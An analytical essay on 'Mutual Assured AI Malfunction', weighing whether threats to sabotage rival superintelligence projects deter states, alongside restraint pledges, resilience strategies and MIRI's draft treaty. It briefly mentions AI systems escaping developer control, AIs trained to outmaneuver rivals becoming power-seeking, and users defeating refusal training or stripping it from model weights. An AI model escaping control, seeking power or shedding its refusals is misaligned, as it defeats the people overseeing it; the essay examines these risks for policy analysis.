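Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could itself restrain states. Critics have questioned nearly every step in their argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### The case for MAIM

Suppose the United States starts a project that would give it sole control of a superintelligence. If the project succeeds, American scientists could use the AI to develop new weapons far faster than anyone else, and China might lose even its nuclear deterrent. If the developers lose control of the AI, it could destroy China along with the United States. China would therefore have a reason to disable the project whether or not it expects the Americans to stay in control. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even America's allies would have reason for alarm, because a runaway AI would threaten them too.

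If American leaders expect China to wreck their AI project before it is finished, they do better to develop AI more slowly and let China see what they are doing. China has the same reason for restraint, because its data centers are also exposed.

The argument depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously, and several critics doubt they will. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and that military hackers already have orders to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. They are probably right that some means of sabotage will be ready before political leaders make up their minds about superintelligence. But an agency that has broken into a data center's network still needs permission to do serious damage there, and a skeptical president or general secretary may not give it.

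Critics have also questioned whether such a threat is legitimate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, called it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe the bid for dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defense. There is little support for that claim in the United Nations Charter, since training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as security officials understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

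### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. A state under MAD threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so it never has to carry out the threat if nobody attacks. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it is complete. If the rival continues anyway, the state must either attack in peacetime or reveal that it was bluffing.

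Strategists call these two approaches deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis notes that credible denial usually seems more stable and less likely to escalate. In his example, a country gives weapons to an ally so that an invasion would fail. The ally uses those weapons only if someone invades. A state that relies on MAIM has to attack first, so it may not get the stability that denial usually brings.

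Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and doubt that any of them clearly carries over to AI:

| What nuclear deterrence relies on | The situation with AI |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable event to respond to | Gradual progress with no obvious point at which to act |
| Warning in time | Projects that a state may hide, with abilities that outsiders struggle to judge |
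| Knowing who attacked | Attacks that may be hard to trace |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | No one knows whether the ability to hit back would survive |
| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Sabotage that may fail or cause only a delay |
| Weapons that stay under human control | AI systems that may not |
| Leaders who all understand the danger | Leaders who may never have heard of MAIM |

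Hendrycks and Khoja object that this comparison holds MAIM to the wrong standard, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. They have a point, since a saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike and can ruin a training run without anyone learning who did it. But a state that wants to stop a project needs timely warning and reliable weapons at least as much as one that wants to retaliate.

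Hendrycks and Khoja see a closer parallel in the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. They made this comparison in September 2025, five months before a second American and Israeli attack led to a wider war. Iran had known for about two decades that either country might bomb its nuclear sites. The threat may have helped keep it from building a weapon, since Iran enriched uranium no further than 60 percent. But Iran kept the program and put an important plant under a mountain. If states treat AI the same way, the threat of sabotage might hold a rival back for years and still lead to war.

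### Would a rival notice in time?

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about, and it may attack one that isn't dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold describes both mistakes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture in China, and China could then reach superintelligence first. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

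Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also expects many laboratories, some with several sites, to contribute to superintelligence, so intelligence agencies would have many places to watch. China may find it easier to watch American laboratories than the United States does to watch Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to their government, though Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to examine.

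False alarms could be common even if intelligence is good. Suppose 5 out of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and an agency identifies 90 percent of these but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. It will raise about 14 alarms, of which 9 or 10 will be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three.

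Leaders might accept many false alarms if they thought missing one real project would end their country's independence. Arnold fears that this could start a spiral. Each government would worry that the other suspected it of being close to superintelligence and was about to attack, so each would be tempted to attack first. Both would also have reason to spread false information that made their programs look weaker. This could protect a project for a while, but if the other side discovered the deception, it would trust even accurate reassurances less.

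Spying can itself cause alarm, because an agent who reports on a laboratory's progress can usually copy its methods too, and the laboratory can't tell whether a rival is spying to track its progress or to get ahead. American and Soviet leaders tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold doubts that governments would tolerate it when a stolen algorithm might decide who dominates the world.

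Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are mostly complaints about AI races in general. With or without MAIM, Chinese leaders would have to guess how far the Americans had got, and poor information could lead them to attack by mistake. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM causes the underlying fear. But a government that adopts MAIM will prepare attacks and train officials to see sabotage as a normal response. Each false alarm would then be more likely to end in an attack, so the overall risk of a mistaken attack would rise unless talks and inspections made false alarms much rarer.

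A state that correctly identifies a dangerous project must still act in time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI use the term breakout time for how long a country would need to secretly advance beyond the level of AI that its rivals tolerate. The rivals must detect the project and respond within that time. For example, if spies need three months to notice the work, leaders one month to decide, and hackers two months to do enough damage, MAIM can work only if breakout takes more than six months.

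Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, superintelligence would follow fully automated AI research by months to years. In the example, two years would leave plenty of time, but four months would be too short. Their answer therefore holds only for the longer intervals in that range.

### Which activity would justify an attack?

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs building the next generation. He thought this would take months and that rivals could see it and sabotage it.

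Abecassis thinks this threshold comes about as late as one could. A rival that waited for fully automated research would have almost no room for error. It would also have trouble saying when a company had reached that point. If AI did 60 percent of a company's research in January, 70 percent in March and 80 percent in May, no single month would bring a change big enough to justify an attack. The company could also keep a few employees to approve the AI's experiments, and truthfully claim that people were still involved.

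A threshold based on what models can do would come earlier, but Abecassis sees problems with it too. A company that trains a better programming model to sell to customers will probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it doesn't want one. Developers can't reliably predict how good a new model will be at a particular task, such as finding software flaws. After training, engineers can make the model more capable by giving it tools or teaching it new techniques. Foreign analysts would have to judge all this with less evidence than the company has.

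Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a threshold has to be exact to deter rivals. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Their pilots don't know exactly what would make NATO shoot, but they would probably take more risks if they were sure it never would.

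These examples show that deterrence does not always need a precise line, but they are less reassuring about AI. Destroying a country's power grid is obviously hostile, and a state at peace gives up little by not doing it. Training a better model, however, is ordinary business, and a company that stops early loses customers to its competitors. The company therefore has a strong incentive to go as close to a vague limit as it can, and it may cross it without realizing.

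Hendrycks and Khoja think a small act of sabotage could make the limit clear if talks fail to do so. But the victim would understand the message only if it noticed the sabotage, knew who was responsible and could tell which activity had provoked it. If the aim is only to stop a project, the victim may not need to know who was responsible.

Abecassis would prefer to set limits much earlier, for instance on making advanced chips or on collecting large numbers of them in data centers, both of which rivals could see more easily. Such limits would delay many useful applications of AI. The United States also already has enormous data centers, so the limit would have to be set above the size of today's largest sites, or governments would have to agree to take some of their chips out of use.

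### Would a state stop in order to avoid sabotage?

Even a clearly understood threat of sabotage may not deter a rival. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged, because either way the program is gone. The state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

A hypothetical example illustrates when the threat of sabotage would deter a state. Suppose the state values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and a ruined project at 0, leaving aside what the project costs. If it gets nothing for stopping, even a 95 percent chance of sabotage won't deter it, because continuing is worth 5 on average and stopping is worth 0. If its rival offers to stop too, the state might value the mutual halt at 30, since it would no longer have to fear the rival's AI. It would then continue only if its chance of success were above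 30 percent. An attacker could also threaten further punishment, such as sanctions, that would lower the state's payoff by another 20.

| | Chance of being stopped needed to deter, if stopping brings nothing | The same, if the rival stops too |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage only | 100% | 70% |
| Sabotage and further punishment | 83% | 58% |

Rehman and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against a state that demands a halt from its rival while continuing its own work. Delaney thinks that if China was worried enough to sabotage America's AI, it would probably agree to limit its own, and that this would make an American halt more likely. In this example, the offer to stop matters more than the extra punishment, but the offer helps only if the United States can check that China has stopped.

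In the example, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither state gains by changing course alone, if each state would have a more than 70 percent chance of stopping the other's project. This counts against the claim in *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that MAIM never settles into such an equilibrium. But nobody knows the real chance of stopping a project, and two governments with different estimates could each think they had made the sensible choice until one attacked the other.

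Abecassis doubts that sabotage alone could be that reliable. If it only delays a project, a state that sees world dominance or its own survival at stake will put up with the delay. The attacker would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make the policy much more dangerous. But he also sees some hope, because governments often dislike gambling. A leader might decline a 40 percent chance of dominance if failure meant losing a huge investment and perhaps starting a war.

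Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would continue at any cost once it saw the full response it could expect. But they argue that threats would be useful even against a rival that did. It would have to spend money and time protecting its data centers, and it might choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This argument supports a more modest claim than deterrence, that MAIM might slow a determined rival. Those next steps presumably include force, and if states used it, the threat of sabotage would no longer be keeping the peace.

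### Would anyone believe the threat?

The United States could also try to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, protect its data centers and keep its progress secret. China would then have to weigh the danger of American superintelligence against the danger of nuclear war, without being sure that its attack would work. A defender of MAIM who commented on their essay called such threats "effective hardening" and agreed that they were a plausible, though destabilizing, way to protect a project.

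China would have particular trouble making a believable threat of missile strikes. Delaney notes that if China launched one of its long-range missiles, such as the DF-41, the United States apparently couldn't know that the warhead was conventional. An attempt to destroy one data center could look like the start of a nuclear war. American leaders know that China understands this risk, so they would have reason to doubt the threat.

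Threats of cyberattack are easier to believe than threats of missile strikes, because states already hack each other. Delaney and the defenders of MAIM expect an attacker to start with cyberattacks and escalate gradually, so that the victim has time to see that the attacker isn't bluffing. But the later steps would be just as dangerous. If the United States absorbed the cyberattacks and continued its AI program, China would again have to choose between backing down and firing missiles.

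One of Delaney's readers thought China was about 95 percent likely to use milder forms of sabotage against American AI, but only about 20 percent likely to go as far as direct strikes. The United States would probably respond with sabotage too, since that would let officials hit back without going to war. The reader expected a few years of steady, low-level sabotage in which both countries kept making progress on AI. That would be much better than a war, but it would lack the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce.

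### When sabotage stops working

MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to attack, and they may not. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a leading project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software. Better surveillance could make it harder to bribe an employee or plant a device. A rival left with only missiles might strike the wrong place, because a project trying to avoid attack would also try to hide which data center was training its best model.

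Falling training costs could create the same problem. Delaney's reader assumed that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model of a given ability to a third each year. On that assumption, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. At that price a government could train a dangerous model at a small secret site, and its rivals would have no obvious target to sabotage.

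Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that MAIM is temporary. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a system that lets them check on one another. This answers the objection that MAIM can't last forever, but only if governments use the time well. If they use it to bury data centers and perfect their cyber weapons, governments will be more dangerous to each other when MAIM breaks down.

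Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that MAIM can work only if leaders on both sides believe in it. An American president who had never taken superintelligence seriously might approve a large new project without realizing that Beijing saw it as a bid for dominance. They worry that rivals might train their AIs to outmaneuver each other, which would make those systems more inclined to seek power for themselves. But a slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. A race without deterrence could also lead to nuclear war, and they don't claim to know which path is riskier.

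Barnett and Scher compare a world of mutual sabotage with three alternatives. Their ratings are judgments, and MIRI openly favors an international halt:

| Scenario | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Countries agree on a halt | Low | Low |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | Medium |
| The US government races for dominance | High | High |

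On this view, threats of sabotage make it less likely that an AI escapes control, because they slow everyone down, but they don't make war less likely than it would be if the United States raced for dominance. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether mutual sabotage will come about or how stable it would be, but it needs little cooperation, so governments could end up in it without choosing it. They add that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, companies could still rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it.

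### Measures that might make the threat safer

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want governments to rely on threats alone, so they propose several measures to make MAIM more stable. Some would make an attack less likely, and others would mainly limit the damage from one.

One measure is to make the steps of escalation known in advance. If American officials know that China intends to stop at cyberattacks unless a project reaches a certain stage, they are less likely to mistake a power failure at a data center for the start of a war. This should make severe attacks rarer, but it could make mild ones more common, because each government would know roughly how much sabotage the other would tolerate.

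Another proposal is to build data centers in remote places, away from cities and important military sites. Fewer people would die in a strike, and the victim might respond less violently. But an attack that would kill fewer people is also easier to order. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 percent, and an attack has a 30 percent chance of leading to war. The overall risk of war is then 3 percent. If remote sites double the chance of an attack but cut the chance that it leads to war to 10 percent, the overall risk falls to 2 percent. If they instead quadruple the chance of an attack, with the same cut, the overall risk rises to 4 percent.

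Inspections do more to prevent attacks, because they can clear up the false alarms that worry Arnold. If foreign inspectors could confirm that a data center was only running a chatbot for customers, nobody would have a reason to bomb it. Inspectors might also discover a real bid for dominance, but a state planning one would probably refuse to let them in. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state can't convincingly threaten to attack a dangerous project if it needs inspections to find out which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that ordinary spying is good enough to start the process, and at present it may well be. Abecassis's objection would be harder to answer once projects became more secretive.

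Defenders of MAIM also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects too well, so that a frightened rival can hack into a data center instead of firing missiles at it. But the same weaknesses help criminals and terrorists. Barnett and Scher conclude that security would have to be strong enough to keep such groups out but weak enough to let rival states in, which is a difficult standard to meet. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it achieves less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also includes resilience in its alternative to threats of preventive war.

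The most ambitious measure is a joint off-switch, an agreed way for rivals to shut down advanced AI projects. A state that could stop a dangerous training run by following a procedure would have little reason to attack the data center. This proposal could do more than any other to reduce both the chance of an attack and the harm from one, but it is also the hardest to set up. Barnett and Scher ask what a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like, and don't have an answer. The switch would not cover secret sites. Each government would also have to trust the other not to use it for unrelated reasons, such as shutting down American data centers during a crisis over Taiwan.

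### A prediction and a policy

The debate over MAIM mixes two claims: that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival that seems close to dominance, and that governments should accept this situation and try to keep it stable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original proposal didn't clearly separate the prediction from the advice, and the defender who commented on their essay agreed that the proposal could have been clearer.

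The evidence for the prediction is reasonably good for milder sabotage. States have the means, they have attacked nuclear programs in similar ways, and they could do it without starting a war every time. The evidence is much weaker for the further prediction that the victim will give up. Delaney's estimate of about 25 percent for the whole sequence already assumes that the United States would be fairly likely to back down.

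Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the advice. If China is likely to sabotage American AI, an American president could protect the data centers and threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a president who accepts MAIM gives up the chance to use an American lead to make the world more democratic. Conversely, someone who thinks China is unlikely to act might wish it would, because they fear a company will otherwise build an AI nobody can control.

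Delaney suggests comparing three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Which policy looks best depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much better or worse sharing the future with China would be than American dominance. People who agree about everything in the sabotage debate can still disagree about these questions.

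Relying on MAIM, rather than just predicting it, is also risky because the United States can decide how exposed its own data centers are but can't make China leave its data centers exposed. If Washington held back on security to reassure Beijing, and China then moved its best work underground, China could still sabotage American AI, but the United States would have lost most of its ability to respond in kind.

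## Preparing to strike, showing restraint, or agreeing on limits

Governments have alternatives to a standoff in which each side leaves its data centers exposed to sabotage. The United States could prepare to attack if China pulls ahead, or try to convince China that it has nothing to fear from American AI. It could also make itself less vulnerable, or agree with China on limits. Each policy addresses a different step by which fear could lead to war, and each could backfire.

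| Policy | Link it targets | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to attack | The rival's belief that it can pull ahead safely | The rival hides its work, speeds it up or attacks first |
| Restraint | Fear of what the winner will do | The rival doesn't believe the promise, or wrongly believes it |
| Resilience | The hope that an attack would work | The rival attacks before the defenses are ready |
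| Agreed limits | The shift in power itself | Someone has to enforce the limits, perhaps by force |

### What the CNAS report recommends

The most widely reported case for preparing an attack is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would change the competition between the United States and China.

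Stokes makes nine recommendations in the report, none of them for bombing. The closest is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, track the inputs to AGI, keep American technology out of China's AI, and create diplomatic channels with both China and allies.

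Stokes discusses what a state that has fallen behind could do. It could infiltrate the leader's AGI systems or attack them through computer networks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His final option is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation. Conventional weapons could destroy a data center, but bombing one in China would cross a threshold that neither country has crossed with the other.

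Press accounts did not consistently distinguish between listing an option and recommending it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes writes that the United States "could" try sabotage. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* uses the same quotation but introduces it with "should". Both articles also claim that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable.

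The headlines had some basis. Stokes wants the government to examine whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures could work, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on September 3, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence would justify such action. He is asking the government to prepare for a decision about strikes, not to launch them.

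His own analysis weakens the case for an attack. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost, and it might sometimes fail. It is also not clear that China is trying to win a race to AGI. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the main goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. If AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, American leaders may never see a clear moment to act.

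Stokes thinks China's alleged history of stealing American technology would justify stealing its AGI. But he notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organized to collect technological secrets. Theft also wouldn't stop a Chinese AI that had escaped its makers' control.

### Would publishing the options deter China?

Chinese media responded angrily. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the report "highly inflammatory" and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons and promised that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed. Another outlet, Guancha (观察者网), put the charge of extreme recklessness in its headline. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) objects that the report uses a hypothetical technology to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and so pushes technological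 competition toward a shooting war.

The Global Times also worried about who might read the report in Washington. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated White House policy on the region, and the newspaper thought some of Stokes's ideas could eventually become official policy in the same way. Stokes had said at a think-tank event that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications". Within a day or so, the newspaper quoted this as evidence of hostile intent and an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. He was in fact comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, which earlier policymakers had to understand before they could make policy about them.

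Some Americans objected too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centers over how China might or might not use them.

Publishing such options could deter China only if Chinese leaders knew what would trigger an attack and believed that stopping short of it would keep them safe. A think tank can't assure them of either. Stokes's proposal also doesn't name a trigger, because the exercise is meant to find one. Chinese planners therefore learn that influential Americans are thinking about strikes, but not how to avoid one. Their easiest precautions would be to hide more of the work and spread it over more sites, which would leave the United States with worse intelligence later.

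The alarm may be slight, though, because Chinese planners probably already assume that the Pentagon has considered attacking their data centers, and they can learn little about the president's intentions from one report by a former official. An official American exercise would be stronger evidence, especially if its conclusions leaked.

An exercise could also make American leaders more cautious. When officials studied an attack on China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, they concluded that it wasn't worth the risk. But the result may depend on what the players already believe about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have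 required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures give skeptical officials a chance to object, as they did in 1964.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

The United States could try to show that China would survive an American victory in the AI race, instead of threatening China. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if its AI made doing so easy. China would fear "trampling", their word for America using a decisive strategic advantage to end China's existence as an independent state.

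Patell and Guest argue that such a promise would serve American interests, not just Beijing's as American hawks may think, because even a war that the United States won would do the country great harm. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

The harder problem is making the promise believable. Rising powers have always had trouble doing this, and Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes it worse. A penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The leaders who make the promise may also be replaced before they have to keep it, or their aims may change as they gain power.

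States usually show sincerity by accepting a loss. In the simplest case, a government takes the loss immediately, whatever it does later. This works badly here because an aggressive government would accept the loss too. Suppose the loss would prevent a war that would do the United States 50 units of harm. A peaceful American government would give up as many as 50 units to prevent the war. An aggressive one that also expected to gain 100 from dominating China would give up as many as 150, because a war would ruin its plans. If China sees the United States give up 40, it learns nothing about which kind of government it faces. Losses that the United States would have to keep taking, whatever it did, have the same weakness.

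A public promise is different because the government is penalized only if it breaks its word. In the example, the promise would restrain an aggressive government if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 100. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from doing so. A state with a decisive advantage could also ignore foreign pressure. It would still have some reason to prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to restrain it.

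They are more hopeful about escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. Escrow doesn't depend on voters or foreign opinion, but the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and governments have almost no experience with such arrangements.

A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make it impossible for the United States to break its promise. American developers could remove dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons that would overturn the military balance, from their AI systems, or train the systems to refuse to use them even if the president ordered it. If China could be sure that this had worked, it would have no reason to fear being overpowered.

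At present, China couldn't be sure. Users still find ways to make AI systems do things their developers forbade, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. China would have to check the systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even an AI with no military abilities could make scientific discoveries that the armed forces later turned into weapons.

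The guarantee would also have to survive each new generation of AI. Delaney suggested that American systems should block any successor that lacks the same safeguard. Patell and Guest agree that this could solve the problem in principle, but they warn that developers may need to change an AI's goals to correct a mistake, which the guarantee would deliberately make harder. Someone could also use the same method to lock in bad principles permanently.

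For the near future, they therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Adopting the commitment would be a signal even if the government could easily change the specification, and institutional rules could make the commitment harder to remove. Special hardware might stop AI systems from gaining particular abilities, but it may take several years to develop.

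Regular diplomacy could also help. The United States gives up nothing by making private assurances, so China has little reason to believe any one of them. But if officials keep meeting, China can see whether American aims are changing, and the United States can find out whether China believes its promises in time to offer something stronger.

Together, these measures might be enough to prevent an attack even if China remained suspicious. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders saw a 51 percent chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to threaten China's survival. If restraint halved their estimate of the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way, the combined chance would fall to about 26 percent. That is just below the 27 percent at which the declining state attacks after a less generous offer. If China expects to catch up in a few years,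 it also may not need a permanent promise.

China might dismiss sincere American promises of restraint and attack, or it might believe insincere ones and lose its chance to resist. Chinese leaders know about the second possibility, so a friendlier tone from Washington may not reassure them much.

### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI program. Both sides would reassure each other during the race, whereas Patell and Guest want the likely winner to reassure the loser about what happens afterward. An American president who adopted Mazarr's proposal would have trouble justifying an exercise on when to bomb Chinese data centers.

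He doesn't expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence about AI in China and elsewhere, continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall far behind, and above all resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry so that no single attack could disable it. It would also protect its infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, and prepare people to cope when systems fail.

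MAIM is partly meant to restore the certainty of retaliation that kept the peace in the Cold War. Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threats MAIM relies on, because it would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, which he thinks would take nuclear weapons. He may be overstating the difficulty while companies still train their best models at a few enormous sites, since an attacker who only wanted to delay the next model could hit those sites and leave most of the other targets alone.

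His strategy rests on a prediction that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complicated for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly. Factories would need years to turn new designs into products. If so, no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the other, and the more serious danger would come from a long series of smaller threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

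Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might believe in a sudden shift even if he is right that there won't be one. He sees little sign of that belief so far. American leaders think they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as building the best model. If a sudden breakthrough did occur, his strategy would be under great strain. China would see a rival that had promised not to attack, had kept investing heavily in AI, and had made its data centers hard to destroy.

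RAND's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller warn that belief in an overwhelming and lasting prize for the first country to build AGI drives an all-out race. They want to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress, and they look to the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. A country that can ride out a nuclear attack doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first warning. Similarly, a country that could survive a rival's AI breakthrough would not need to do everything it could to prevent it.

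Resilience does the most to prevent war when the state that is falling behind has it. If China is confident that its nuclear forces, power grid and government would survive several years of American superiority, it has less reason to attack. Protecting the American AI industry also gives China less to gain from an attack, but it doesn't reduce China's fear of American superiority. Chinese leaders might even take the protection as a sign that the United States is preparing to seek dominance.

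If Chinese leaders could see that American sites would be safe from attack in three years, they might feel pressure to act before then. American planners could reduce that pressure by first protecting things that would cause less alarm, such as hospitals, the public power grid and the AI models that companies already sell.

### A treaty that stops the race

An agreement could remove the problem by preventing either country from building superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the most dangerous AI development until researchers knew how to make it safe. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

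The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide.

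These limits support each other. By a rough calculation, 16 H100 chips running at typical efficiency would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cheat who secretly linked 100 such groups could do it in under three weeks. Inspectors could therefore ignore a small business with a few chips, but they would have to find out where most of the world's chips were and make sure nobody was combining them. The draft includes chip tracking, inspections, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

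They admit that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. It would also hurt AI companies and financial markets, and its powers might help authoritarian governments. Better training methods could also make a limit based on computation too high.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They note that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so much in it. They argue that the prospect of that power would also tempt a government to sign a treaty and cheat, and that its gain would depend on how long inspectors took to notice.

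### Enforcing the ban

Under the draft treaty, if a state seems about to build superintelligence, members may take "protective actions", including sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The rules also apply to states that never joined.

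Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made the argument more bluntly in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a big computing cluster, he wanted other states to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such projects. When critics accused him of encouraging violence, he replied that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, not attacks by individuals.

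Yudkowsky expects that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The case for a strike depends heavily on how likely that is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an airstrike would certainly stop a secret project but has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a third of humanity. On average, the strike would kill about 3 percent of the world's population. On these figures, the strike would be easy to justify if the project had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, but if the chance were 2 percent, the strike would kill more people on average than the project.

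The state under attack would probably use the lower figure, since it is unlikely to have built a cluster that it expected to be fatal. It might respond as it would to any other foreign attack on its territory, so enforcing the treaty would bring back the danger of war that the treaty was meant to remove. The UN Charter's ban on force would also still legally protect a state that had never joined the treaty.

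A treaty would still have advantages over uncoordinated threats of sabotage. It would define a violation in advance, at a level of AI capability far below superintelligence, which would leave time for inspections and sanctions. A violator would face many countries at once, so it would have less hope of defying them successfully. If the violator had no nuclear weapons, the coalition might stop it without a major war, though the attacks on Iran suggest that the coalition could also end up in a long war.

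If the violator were the United States or China, the coalition would have to choose between tolerating the violation and attacking a nuclear power. The treaty would then depend mostly on each country believing that superintelligence would endanger that country itself. Governments that believed this would seldom need to use force against each other, and governments that didn't would be unlikely to sign.

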